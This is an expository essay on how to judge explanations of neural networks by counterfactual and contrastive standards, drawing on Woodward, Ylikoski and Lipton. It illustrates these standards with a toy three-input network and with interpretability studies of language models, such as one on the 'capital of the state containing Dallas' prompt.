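# Judging interpretability explanations of neural networks by contrastive and counterfactual criteria

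## What is being explained in a neural network, and why a standard is needed

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain why neural networks do what they do. A neural network uses a long series of arithmetic operations to turn an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Engineers design a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs are good enough, but nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to produce them. Researchers have to work out that method afterwards, and those who look for it in the network's internal arithmetic call their work mechanistic interpretability.

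A researcher with a copy of a neural network can read every number in it, repeat any computation exactly and alter any step. Even so, networks remain hard to understand, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They compare the researcher to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. Researchers have developed many methods for producing explanations of networks, but they have no agreed way to judge which of two explanations is better.

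### A network small enough to read

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from units in an earlier layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation on that input. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same, while the activations vary with the input. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. In a language model, the output is a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one).

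A toy network with three inputs and two hidden units has all of these parts. Its inputs a, b and c are each either on (1) or off (0), and it computes the following:

- h1 = max(0, a + b − 1)
- h2 = c
- the output is on when h1 + h2 is at least 1

The unit h1 adds a and b, each with a weight of 1, and a constant of −1. It has no connection to c. The maximum turns a negative result into 0, so h1 is 1 when a and b are both on and 0 otherwise. The unit h2 copies c. The output is on for five of the eight possible inputs, those where "(a and b) or c" is true. In the run a=1, b=1, c=0, h1 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and h2 is 0, so their sum is 1 and the output is on.

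To find out what a unit contributes, researchers change its activation by hand and let the rest of the computation proceed as usual. Such a change comes from outside, touches one variable, and leaves that variable's other causes and the rest of the mechanism as they were; the name for it is an intervention. Two interventions are basic. Ablation sets an activation to zero. Patching replaces it with the value that the same unit took in another run, on a different input. (Usage varies, and some researchers count zeros and averages as patches too.) Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, give the usual measure of the effect. Choose a number M that summarises the output, and subtract its value in the altered run from its value in the normal run. For the toy network M can be the sum h1 + h2. These are some interventions on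 the run a=1, b=1, c=0:

| Change | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| Ablate h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| Ablate h2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| Patch h1 from the run a=1, b=0, c=0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| Patch h1 from the run a=1, b=1, c=1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| Patch h2 from the run a=0, b=0, c=1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | on |

Ablating h1 turns the output off, so on this input the output depends on h1. Ablating h2 changes nothing, but only because h2 was already 0. When c is on and a is off, though, the output depends on h2 alone. The two patches of h1 give different results because in one of the source runs h1 had the same value as it has here. So the finding depends partly on the replacement. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models: substituting a value from another input, setting a constant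 such as zero, and adding noise are different operations, and which components appear important depends on the operation used.

### Four things that go by the name of explanation

Philosophers of science call the fact to be explained the explanandum, and what someone cites to explain it the explanans. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, gives the stock example of a window that shattered (the explanandum) because someone threw a rock at it (the explanans). He recommends stating both whenever one talks about explaining a machine-learning system. This is useful because interpretability researchers use the word "explain" for at least four things.

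Often the thing being explained is a single output. "The output is on because a and b are both on" explains the toy run above and few others. For real models, Anthropic published a method in March 2025 for drawing attribution graphs, which "trace the chain of intermediate steps" between one specific prompt and the model's response (quoted in Willison, 2025). The lines in such a graph measure how strongly one internal pattern fed directly into another on that prompt. Anthropic's researchers applied the method to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the same prompt in three languages ran through similar circuits.

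Other researchers try to work out what a unit stands for. This is easy in the toy network, where h1 stands for "a and b are both on". In large networks a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned to features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that they treat as standing for something. One method for labelling such patterns is the Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. It estimates which tokens the activations partway through a language model make more likely in the output, at that point in the text or later, and uses those tokens as the label. Barez and colleagues point out that the labels can be ambiguous, because many concepts take more than one token to write. A researcher who sees only "photo" cannot tell whether the pattern stands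 for photoperiodism or for something else that begins the same way.

An explanation can also describe the algorithm that produces a behaviour across all the inputs on which it occurs. Barez and colleagues use an example from 2021 that is still among the clearest. Given the sequence A B C A B, a language model tends to continue with C. In a small two-layer model, two attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) together produce this behaviour. At every position, the first head records the preceding token, so the position of C holds a record of B. The second head matches the final B to that record and so retrieves C. This explanation applies to any repeated sequence, unlike an attribution graph, which covers only one prompt.

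An explanation of an algorithm can match every output and still be wrong about how the network computes them. Suppose someone said that the toy network "checks whether a or c is on, checks whether b or c is on, and turns the output on if both checks succeed." This gives the right output on all eight inputs, because "(a or c) and (b or c)" is logically equivalent to "(a and b) or c", but it misdescribes how this network works. Both hidden units are 0 when only a is on, and also when all three inputs are off. The check "a or c" succeeds in the first case and fails in the second, so the hidden layer cannot be carrying it out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate agreement with a network's outputs from agreement with its internal steps. Below, faithfulness means how well an explanation matches what the network computes, whether or not a reader finds the explanation clear.

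The remaining kind of explanation is a model's own account of itself in words, which the toy network cannot give. A language model can answer a question and then generate a paragraph on why it gave that answer. In an illustration from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model answers a question from a heart-disease dataset and explains its answer. A second model reads the explanation and predicts what the first would answer if the question were changed in some way. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar test with human readers as well as language models. These tests are needed because the explanation is also model output, and it may match the computation that produced the answer or merely resemble what people write when asked for reasons.

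### Many explanations and no shared rule

After settling on one of these kinds, a researcher still has to choose among true explanations. In the toy run a=1, b=1, c=0, the output is on because a and b are both on. It is also on because a is on, since the output would have been off if a had been off and b and c had stayed the same. Three other true answers are that h1 is 1, that h1 + h2 reached 1, and that the input satisfies "(a and b) or c". A sixth would write out every weight and every step of the arithmetic. Most people will find some of these answers better than others, but a network with billions of weights has far more true answers, and researchers need a firmer basis than taste for choosing among them.

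Those answers agree with one another, but in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for explanations that conflict. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The network was small enough for them to list its candidate explanations and apply the field's own tests to each.

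One common strategy begins with the network. The researcher looks for a circuit, meaning a part of the network that gives the right outputs by itself, and then interprets the units in it. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that did this perfectly. When they tried to read each unit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", in a way that fitted its activations, they found on average about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. The opposite strategy begins with an algorithm and looks for places in the network where its steps might occur. A place passes the test if changing a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always lead to the same result. They tried only two algorithms, but both passed, and there were 159 perfect ways of locating them in the network.

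As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations under the circuit-first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear and consensual criterion" for choosing among them.

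We don't know how much this tells us about large language models, because these networks and their tasks are tiny. The paper concedes that the problem might shrink at scale, but adds that someone would have to show why. A partial check on a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Choosing among the true answers about the toy run means asking which is the most useful or illuminating. But two of the rival explanations of the "exclusive or" network may attribute different algorithms to it, or put the same algorithm in different places, and then they disagree about how the network works. A standard of usefulness can help with that disagreement only if the rivals lead a reader to expect different things. Otherwise, it may still help a researcher judge which explanation is easier to use, but not which is right.

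Such conflicts have also come up in ordinary research. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two teams, publishing in 2023 and 2024, that analysed the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but proposed mechanisms that were inconsistent with each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that without systematic criteria, researchers can either suspend judgement or fall back on their own preferences. They hold that the lack of a universal way to evaluate explanations has limited the field's progress, and they offer a framework of explanatory virtues for this purpose.

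Mueller and colleagues also find "little unity in the field", with most studies inventing their own evaluations. Barez and colleagues show how this makes methods hard to compare. Researchers who extract features report how accurately those features reconstruct the activations, while researchers who find circuits report how much of a behaviour the circuit recovers. Both groups may want to steer a model's outputs with their results, but neither score shows which method is better for steering.

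Barez and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, a test that works for any form of explanation. Some people predict a model's behavior on new inputs with the explanation and others without it, and the explanation's score is the difference in accuracy between the two groups. According to a similar general account in the philosophy of science, the better of two explanations is the one that lets a reader draw more correct conclusions about what would have happened had things been different. This standard takes the reader's limits into account. A complete list of a network's weights determines what the network would have done on any input, but no person can work through billions of multiplications to find out. Can we choose between explanations of a neural network by comparing how many correct conclusions a limited reader can draw from each?

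## Explanations as answers to what-if questions

This standard rests on an account of explanation that the philosopher James Woodward set out most fully in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his account, explaining a fact means showing what it depends on. Someone who knows this can work out how things would have gone in other circumstances, and so can answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", or what-if questions for short. Woodward (1997) had already written that an explanation places the fact being explained among alternative possibilities and shows how the conditions it cites determine which one occurs.

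### Woodward's definition

The definition covers any fact of the form "the variable Y has the value y". In the toy run a=1, b=1, c=0, Y is the output and y is "on". An explanans for this fact has two parts. One is a generalisation that relates changes in some other variable X to changes in Y, such as "the output is on when a is on, and off otherwise". The other is a statement of the value that X actually has, here "a is on". Together they explain the fact if they meet three conditions:

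1. The explanans and the explanandum are true, or approximately true.
2. According to the generalisation, Y has the value y when an intervention gives X its actual value.
3. At least one intervention on X would change Y, and the generalisation gives the correct new value of Y for it.

"On when a is on" meets the second condition because a and the output are both on. It also meets the third, because turning a off while leaving b and c unchanged turns the output off, as the generalisation implies. The first condition is harder to judge, since the rule is wrong for three of the eight possible inputs. However, Woodward does not require a generalisation to be free of errors or to cover more than one alternative case.

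Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use a formula for the height of a plant to show how low this standard is. The formula adds a constant times the water the plant receives, another constant times the fertiliser, and an error term. It fails if someone gives the plant a whole season's water on the last day. They still count it as explanatory, because it gives roughly the right change in height for some changes in water and fertiliser, but they call its explanations shallow.

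The definition applies to a network N with little change. An explanation of N's output on an input X₁ is a rule G whose output is within a chosen margin of N's on both X₁ and at least one other input X₂ for which N gives a different output. Here X is the network's input, but Woodward's X can be any variable on which someone could intervene. So "on when h1 is 1" also explains the toy run, and ablating h1 is an intervention that confirms it.

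### Why direction matters

A 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees. Anyone who knows the sun's angle can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow's length. The pole's height explains the shadow's length, but not the other way around.

The older deductive-nomological model of explanation cannot draw this distinction. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) describes an explanation under this model as a sound deductive argument with at least one law of nature among its premises. Both flagpole calculations fit that description. Woodward's third condition separates them, because sawing the pole down to 5 metres shortens the shadow to 5 metres, but shortening the shadow to 5 metres by shining a lamp on its far half leaves the pole at 10 metres.

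A computer program could calculate the height of a pole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun. Entering a different shadow length changes the program's answer, so the shadow length explains the answer. An explanation of a network likewise has to follow the direction of the network's computation, even where cause and effect in the world run the other way. For example, a diagnostic network may predict a disease from its symptoms, although the disease caused the symptoms.

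The same holds inside a network. A researcher who sees that h1 is 1 can infer that a and b are both on, but setting h1 to 0 doesn't change a or b. So the value of h1 helps explain the output but not the input.

### Whether one counterfactual is enough

Woodward's definition requires a generalisation, but a well-known proposal for explaining automated decisions does not. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested in 2018 that an explanation should state the values that led to a decision and then give different values that would have led to another, with everything else unchanged. For example, someone refused a loan might learn that a certain higher income would have secured it. A computer can find such statements more easily than generalisations because the search for them is a well-defined problem.

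An objection from Woodward's side is that a single counterfactual explains an event only when it suggests a generalisation to the listener. Suppose a baseball breaks a window. "Had the ball been slower, the window would not have broken" seems to explain what happened because listeners already know that glass breaks when something hits it fast enough, and they fill that in. "Had the Earth been much more massive, the window would not have broken" is also true, because stronger gravity would have pulled the ball to the ground before it reached the glass. But a listener who doesn't think of gravity learns almost nothing from this counterfactual.

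The example of the Earth's mass combines two faults, though. Adding the missing generalisation, Newton's laws, makes the statement intelligible, but most people would still not accept it as the reason why the window broke, because they weren't wondering what would have happened if the Earth were heavier.

The toy network gives the objection better support. "Had a been off, the output would have been off" determines the output for two of the eight inputs, the actual one and the one that differs from it only in a. The output for each of the other six could be on or off, so 2⁶ = 64 different rules fit what the reader has learned. The simplest, "on when a is on", is wrong for three inputs.

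A tool called LORE leaves similar gaps. In one example, it explains a loan refusal with a rule about a clerk under 26 who has an income of 800 and no car, and adds separately that an income above 900 would have secured the loan. This doesn't show what would happen at an income of 850. In a stranger case, an image classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. That counterfactual is baffling without a generalisation, such as that the classifier tends to label mostly yellow pictures as bananas.

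Experiments with people only partly support the objection. Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) tested explanations of a system that advised on insulin doses. People who saw two contrasting example cases with each decision did no better than people who saw no explanation, either at naming the factor that mattered or at predicting the system's advice. People who saw a rule did better at naming the factor, but no better at predicting. The researchers suspected that their rules were too narrow, since each covered only one decision. Lim and colleagues (2009) found that people predicted most accurately when they were given rules. The two experiments suggest that a rule helps a reader to predict only if it applies to more than the case it explains.

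The bank's customer may not care about any of this. If they only want the loan, one counterfactual answers their question. How much a missing generalisation matters therefore depends on what the reader wants to know.

### Understanding as an ability

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, gives a reason, taken partly from Wittgenstein, for judging an explanation by whether its reader can answer questions correctly. In his view, understanding something is an ability rather than an experience or a state of mind. A person who understands a thing knows what depends on what in it, and so can make correct inferences about it. Many of these inferences are counterfactual: what would have happened if something had been different, or what will happen if someone changes it.

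People can show this ability by controlling the thing, for instance by repairing it when it fails. If they cannot intervene, they can predict what it will do. They can also explain it to others, which science requires, because someone may predict or handle a thing well without being able to state the principles behind it. For example, a person who has used a language model for months may have a good sense of what it will get wrong but be unable to say why. Ylikoski therefore accepts prediction as one sign of understanding but does not equate the two. A person understands a thing better the more of its behavior they can control, predict or explain.

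Readers may find an explanation satisfying and feel that they understand, yet still be unable to answer what-if questions. They can also have this ability without the feeling, so Ylikoski treats the feeling as a fallible indicator of understanding.

Erasmus and colleagues argue against tying explanation to understanding in this way. They argue that an explanation remains an explanation however complex it becomes. If a conclusion follows from a law, it also follows from a hundred smaller laws that together imply that law, even if nobody can keep track of them all. By the same reasoning, a complete record of the arithmetic in a large network explains its output. They grant that complexity can make an explanation harder to understand, less preferable or even bad. Their claim is about what counts as an explanation, so someone can accept it and still rank explanations by how much readers can infer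 from them.

Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, distinguishes how much true what-if information an explanation contains from how easily people can access it. By that distinction, a full list of a network's weights is complete but almost unusable.

### Five dimensions of explanatory power

Woodward's conditions set a threshold, and many explanations pass it. To compare those that do, Ylikoski and Kuorikoski (2010), in *Dissecting explanatory power*, propose a measure built on both ideas so far. An explanation's power is the range of what-if questions that it answers, weighted by how much those questions matter in theory and in practice. They apply this measure to five qualities for which people commonly praise explanations:

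- non-sensitivity: how far background conditions can change before the explanation stops holding
- precision (contrast precision, in the terms used here): how finely the explanation specifies the fact and its foils, the alternatives with which it contrasts the fact
- factual accuracy: how free the explanation is of false simplifications
- degree of integration: how well the explanation connects with other knowledge
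- cognitive salience: how easily a reader can grasp the explanation and reason with it

Each of these is a merit because it affects which what-if questions a reader can answer. Ylikoski and Kuorikoski add that the five merits are only partly independent and often conflict.

Factual accuracy concerns idealisations, which are assumptions people build into an explanation knowing they are false. Lisciandra (2025) restates the criterion in *Explanatory norms and interdisciplinary research*: of two explanations at the same level of abstraction, the one with fewer idealisations is better. The level of abstraction must be the same because leaving something out is different from getting it wrong. "The ball fell because she let go of it" leaves out the air but is true, whereas a Newtonian calculation that sets air resistance to zero is false of any fall through air. The error hardly matters for a steel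 ball dropped from a table, but the calculated time for a feather is badly wrong.

The toy network can also be idealised. A researcher could simplify h1 by dropping the maximum, so that h1 is a + b − 1 even when that is negative. The output is then on when a + b + c is at least 2, which means at least two inputs are on. This rule is right for seven of the eight inputs and fails only when c alone is on. The false assumption makes the rule slightly less accurate, but the reader can apply it just by counting.

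With three inputs, simplifying isn't worth the lost accuracy, since the exact rule is hardly more difficult. In a large network, a reader might get more right answers from a simplified account than from an exact one that nobody can follow. Saatsi says that idealisations reduce the true information in an explanation but can make what remains easier to use. Factual accuracy then conflicts with cognitive salience, and the better explanation is the one that leaves the reader with more correct conclusions overall.

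Ylikoski's shorter 2009 list of these qualities omits integration, whose value is less obvious. In *Mathematics and Explanatory Generality*, Knowles and Saatsi (2019) count a connection with other theory as a merit when it lets people answer more what-if questions about a given fact, or answer them more easily. In their example, Newton explained the tides by gravity, and William Thomson later connected this explanation with Fourier analysis, a general method for breaking a complicated repeating pattern into simple waves. People could then ask and answer many new questions about the tide in a particular place.

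Knowles and Saatsi also give an example in which an explanation is no better for applying to more systems. A philosopher fails to divide 23 ideas evenly among the three sections of a paper, because 23 is not divisible by 3. The same arithmetic explains why a mother cannot share 23 strawberries equally among three children. Knowles and Saatsi deny that also covering the strawberries makes this a better explanation of the philosopher's failure. It is better because it lets the philosopher work out what would happen with 24 ideas, or with 304. Hitchcock and Woodward similarly hold that an explanation gains depth by generalizing to other possible states of the same system, not to other systems.

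Some explanations of neural networks seem to be counterexamples. One image classifier relied on fingers to recognise a tench, a fish that anglers like to hold up for the camera. A natural explanation is that networks come to rely on any feature that regularly accompanies the right label in their training data. This explanation applies to many other networks, and its breadth seems to be part of what makes it good. But it also supports the conclusion that this classifier would probably have relied less on fingers if the training photographs had included plenty of tench without hands. A reader who knew only that the classifier responded to fingers could not have drawn that conclusion. The connection with a general theory of training therefore improves the explanation by the standard that Knowles and Saatsi set.

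Lisciandra points out that integrating explanations usually means making them more abstract to show how they connect, and that they may lose accuracy or precision in the process.

### Ranking explanations of the toy network

The toy network's actual run has only seven alternatives, so we can check every what-if question about its inputs. The table shows these checks for three rules. Each rule gives "on" in the case it describes and "off" otherwise.

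| a, b, c | Network | On when a is on | On when a and b are on | On when c is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | off | off | off | off |
| 0, 0, 1 | on | off (wrong) | off (wrong) | on |
| 0, 1, 0 | off | off | off | off |
| 0, 1, 1 | on | off (wrong) | off (wrong) | on |
| 1, 0, 0 | off | on (wrong) | off | off |
| 1, 0, 1 | on | on | off (wrong) | on |
| 1, 1, 0 (actual run) | on | on | on | off (wrong) |
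| 1, 1, 1 | on | on | on | on |
| Right | | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The full rule, "(a and b) or c", is right on all eight inputs and ranks first, as it should. Below it, the ranking by count is odd. "On when c is on" scores seven, but the one input it gets wrong is the run that needs explaining, so it fails Woodward's second condition and does not explain this run at all. "Always on" scores five, the same as "on when a is on" and "on when a and b are on", but it fails the third condition because it is wrong about every change that turns the output off. A count is therefore useful only for comparing explanations that already meet the definition.

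That still leaves "on when a is on" and "on when a and b are on" tied at five. Most people would prefer the rule that mentions b, because turning b off in the actual run turns the output off. One way to reflect this preference is to count only the inputs that would have changed the output. "On when a and b are on" is right about all three of these, and "on when a is on" is right about two. But the full rule is also right about all three, so it now ties with "on when a and b are on". The original count also has a tie at the top, because a plain list of the eight inputs and their outputs is right every time, as the full rule is. With thirty variables, though, the list would have more than a billion lines.

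Hitchcock and Woodward give a further reason not to judge an explanation by how many what-if questions it answers correctly. They construct a formula that agrees with Galileo's law of falling bodies at scattered heights and disagrees with it everywhere in between. Adding more heights would give the formula more correct answers, but they refuse to call it explanatory. They compare it to a broken watch, which is exactly right twice a day. They instead require a generalisation to hold for all changes within some neighbourhood of the actual values.

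In the toy network, the neighbourhood might be the three inputs that differ from the actual run in a single place. The explanation "on when a and b are on" is right for all three, while "on when a is on" fails when b is off. This works because heights and switches have an obvious measure of distance, which sentences lack. Adding the word "not" to a prompt is a small change by one measure and a complete reversal by another, so a researcher who applies this remedy to a language model must first decide what counts as near.

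### Questions without end

A more basic difficulty with larger networks is that they allow too many what-if questions to list. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. When a variable is continuous, like the speed of a baseball, there are infinitely many what-if questions. A rule that holds for speeds up to 10 metres per second and a rule that holds up to 20 both answer infinitely many questions, so simply counting the questions cannot rank one rule above the other.

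One explanation can still answer every question another does, and more. The rule that holds up to 20 metres per second is right wherever the other is right, and also at higher speeds, so we can compare the two without counting anything. Hitchcock and Woodward compare Newton's laws of motion with special relativity in this way, since special relativity holds at high speeds where Newton's laws fail, and is also more accurate at low speeds. Ylikoski and Kuorikoski define a similar strict ordering for sensitivity, in which one explanation ranks above another if it does better under at least one change in the background and worse under none.

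In the toy network, "on when a or c is on" is better than "on when a is on" because it is right for every input that the simpler rule gets right, and for two more. The full rule is better than both. But this test does not rank "on when a or c is on" above "on when a and b are on". The first is right for seven inputs and the second for five, but when only a is on, the second is right and the first is wrong. The test leaves any two explanations unranked if each is right for an input that the other gets wrong.

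A physiological theory of plant growth would hold in many circumstances where the water-and-fertiliser formula fails, but it might be slightly less accurate about ordinary watering. Hitchcock and Woodward expect that in biology and the social sciences, the deeper theory will often be less accurate within a narrow range. Sometimes there is no need to choose between explanations. When a, b and c are all on, for example, a and b together would have been enough to turn the output on, and so would c alone. In such cases, Ylikoski and Kuorikoski see no legitimate reason to pick one explanation over the other, and prefer a fuller one that includes both.

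The other way to deal with endless questions is to weight them by purpose, as Ylikoski and Kuorikoski's measure does. A natural weight is how often each input occurs. Suppose that a and b are each on half the time, independently of each other and of c. If c is on 10 percent of the time, the rule "on when a and b are on" is right 92.5 percent of the time and the rule "on when a is on" is right 72.5 percent of the time. If c is on 90 percent of the time, the figures are 32.5 and 52.5 percent, so the order reverses. The two rules differ on only two inputs, a alone and a together with c, so their ranking depends on which of those inputs has more weight. It is practical to estimate these frequencies from a sample of real inputs even when there are too many possible inputs to list.

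Weighting inputs does not give a single ranking of explanations for readers with different purposes. Someone who wants to know what a model usually does will give common inputs a lot of weight, while someone looking for rare but dangerous outputs will give them little. The two can disagree about which explanation is better without either being mistaken. Lisciandra reports a lasting disagreement of this kind between scientific fields. Economists use general principles of rational choice to explain how social networks form, and they regard sociologists' explanations, which appeal to social norms, as ad hoc.

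Explanations that lead to the same answer on every question score the same under any weighting. If the questions concern only inputs and outputs, "(a and b) or c" ties with "(a or c) and (b or c)", even though the second misdescribes how the toy network works. Asking what would happen if a researcher set h2 to 0 in the actual run breaks the tie. A reader who knows that h2 carries c can work out that the output would stay on, because c is off and h2 is already 0. A reader who believes that h1 computes "a or c" and h2 computes "b or c" would wrongly expect the output to turn off, because on that account both must be on.

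## Contrast and precision: why this output rather than that one

Someone who asks why a language model answered "Austin" usually wants to know why it didn't give a particular other answer, such as "Houston". Naming that other answer narrows the relevant what-if questions about the model to those about changes that would have favoured one answer over the other.

### Fact, foil and contrast class

"Why did Adam eat the apple?", an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, can express several questions. Gijsbers (2017), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, lists three:

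- Why did Adam eat the apple, rather than throw it away?
- Why did Adam eat the apple, rather than some other fruit?
- Why did Adam, rather than Satan, eat the apple?

"Because he was hungry" explains why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, but not why he chose it over other fruit, which would have fed him just as well. It explains why Adam, rather than Satan, ate the apple only if Satan wasn't hungry.

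In a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact and Q is the foil. Several foils for the same fact form a contrast class. A question with a contrast class breaks up into simpler questions, one for each foil. For example, "why Austin rather than Houston or Sacramento?" becomes "why Austin rather than Houston?" and "why Austin rather than Sacramento?" Ylikoski (2001) points out in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation* that if the same answer works for both, one of the foils is unnecessary.

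In 1990, the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a "difference condition", which Miller quotes in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018). Under this condition, an answer to "why P rather than Q?" has to name a cause of P that had no counterpart for Q in what actually happened. Lipton calls the missing counterpart a "corresponding event", meaning one that would have been related to Q as the cause of P was related to P.

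In Lipton's example, he went to see the play *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* because he preferred contemporary plays. His preference was a cause of his going to *Jumpers*, and no similar preference drew him to *Candide*. It doesn't explain why he went out at all, but it doesn't have to, because the question is only why he saw one play rather than the other.

The condition shortens explanations by leaving out whatever favours fact and foil equally. Suppose an image classifier labels a picture "crow". Someone who asks why might hear about the beak, the feathers, the wings and the colour. But someone who asks why the label is "crow" rather than "magpie" already knows that the picture shows a bird. Miller says a good explanation for them cites what distinguishes the two birds, such as the magpie's white plumage. The beak and feathers become background conditions, which nobody has to list beforehand.

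### Comparing two cases that both happened

Lipton thought that a fact and its foil could both be true. His example was paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, and only a small percentage of them. John has paresis, but his brother Tom, who never had syphilis, does not. John's syphilis explains why he, rather than Tom, has paresis, even though both brothers could have had paresis.

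Ylikoski argues that fact and foil must exclude each other, even in this example. Tom's health stands in for the possibility that John does not have paresis. The question is why John has the disease rather than being free of it like Tom, and John cannot both have it and lack it. *Dissecting explanatory power* analyzes all the supposed exceptions the same way, as questions about why two cases differ.

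The example of the brothers also counts against a proposal to do away with foils. Some philosophers, including Dennis Temple, hold that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?". If answering the second question means explaining both P and not-Q, we would have to explain why John developed paresis when most people with syphilis don't, and nobody can. We can explain why John, rather than Tom, has paresis, so the contrastive question is easier to answer and must be a different question.

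Miller builds Ylikoski's distinction into a formal model of explanation for artificial intelligence. A counterfactual question has the form "why P rather than Q?", where Q is a hypothetical foil, as in "Why did the model answer 'Austin' rather than 'Sacramento'?" A bi-factual question has the form "why P but Q?", where Q actually happened in another situation, as in "Why did the model answer 'Austin' to this prompt but 'Sacramento' to that one?" Miller calls this second kind of Q a surrogate. Bi-factual questions can also compare one model at two times, such as why it now refuses a request that it accepted before further training.

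Miller knew of no explainable AI work on bi-factual questions, although people do ask them. He cites a study of intensive-care clinicians using a diagnostic system, some of whom wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

A language model produces one token at a time, so only one token can come next, but different tokens can begin the same answer. A model could complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" or with "the city of Austin". Why it began with "Austin" rather than "the" is therefore a question about phrasing. To learn about the answer itself, we need a foil that begins a different answer.

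### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes it with "Austin". In their attribution graph, features for Dallas first activate features for Texas. These then combine with features for the word "capital" and a group they labelled "say a capital" to favour "Austin". A shortcut to the answer exists alongside this two-step route.

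An attribution graph describes a simplified replacement for the model, so the researchers checked it by intervening on the model itself. They did the following:

- When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".
- When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it gave completions that weren't capitals.
- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals.

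These results help explain different contrasts. Swapping the state features changed which capital the model produced, so those features help explain why it output "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". Suppressing the "say a capital" group changed the kind of word it produced, so that group helps explain why it output "Austin" rather than something other than a capital.

The researchers found the California features by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". In Miller's terms, the Oakland run supplied a surrogate. They then moved its features into the Dallas run, which tested a counterfactual about that run. Ylikoski thinks a comparison of two cases is really about this kind of counterfactual.

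The shortcut complicates the explanation. Lipton's condition works best when there is only one difference to find, as Ylikoski notes, and it gives no way to choose among several. The Dallas and Oakland runs differ in their state features, but they may also differ in what the shortcut contributes. Ylikoski's remedy requires a mechanism by which the cited cause ensures that the fact occurs instead of the foil. The swap provides some evidence of one. The prompt still contained "Dallas", so any support that the shortcut gave to "Austin" was too weak to keep it as the output.

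However, Lindsey and colleagues chose how strongly to intervene. They suppressed a group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which goes further than removing it. The swap therefore shows that the state features can decide between "Austin" and "Sacramento", but not how much they normally contribute to the model's preference for "Austin". The example is also a selected success, as the researchers found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

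### Dividing up a score

A small calculation shows how the credit each component gets depends on the foil. The scores below are invented. Two components add to the scores of three possible next tokens, and the model outputs the token with the highest total.

| Component | Austin | Texas | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| State component | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Capital component | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 4 |

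Austin leads Sacramento by 6. The capital component gives both cities 4, so it is part of the background, and the whole lead comes from the state component. The state component alone therefore explains "Austin rather than Sacramento". Austin leads Texas by only 2. The state component gives both tokens 6, so the whole lead comes from the capital component, which alone explains "Austin rather than Texas".

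A token's score, called a logit, affects the output only through its differences from the other tokens' scores. To turn logits into probabilities, a model raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. Without a foil, we might credit the state component with 6 of Austin's 10 points and the capital component with 4. If a third component added 5 to all three tokens' scores, Austin's score would rise to 15, and the new component would get a third of the credit despite having no effect on the output.

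Subtracting the foil's logit from the fact's removes that component, and the difference exactly determines the probability of the fact, given that the next token is one of the two. If the next token is either Austin or Sacramento, the probability that it is Austin is 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or 99.8 percent. If it is either Austin or Texas, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88 percent. This fits Christopher Hitchcock's analysis, which Gijsbers discusses, that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P on the assumption that one of the two happened.

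### Attribution methods and their foils

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, added foils to three existing methods for scoring how much each input token mattered. In their example, GPT-2 completed the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Without a foil, such methods usually pick out the last token, "from". It matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it also makes "crying" and "walking" more likely. The important word was "dog" when the foil was "crying", and "stop" when it was "walking".

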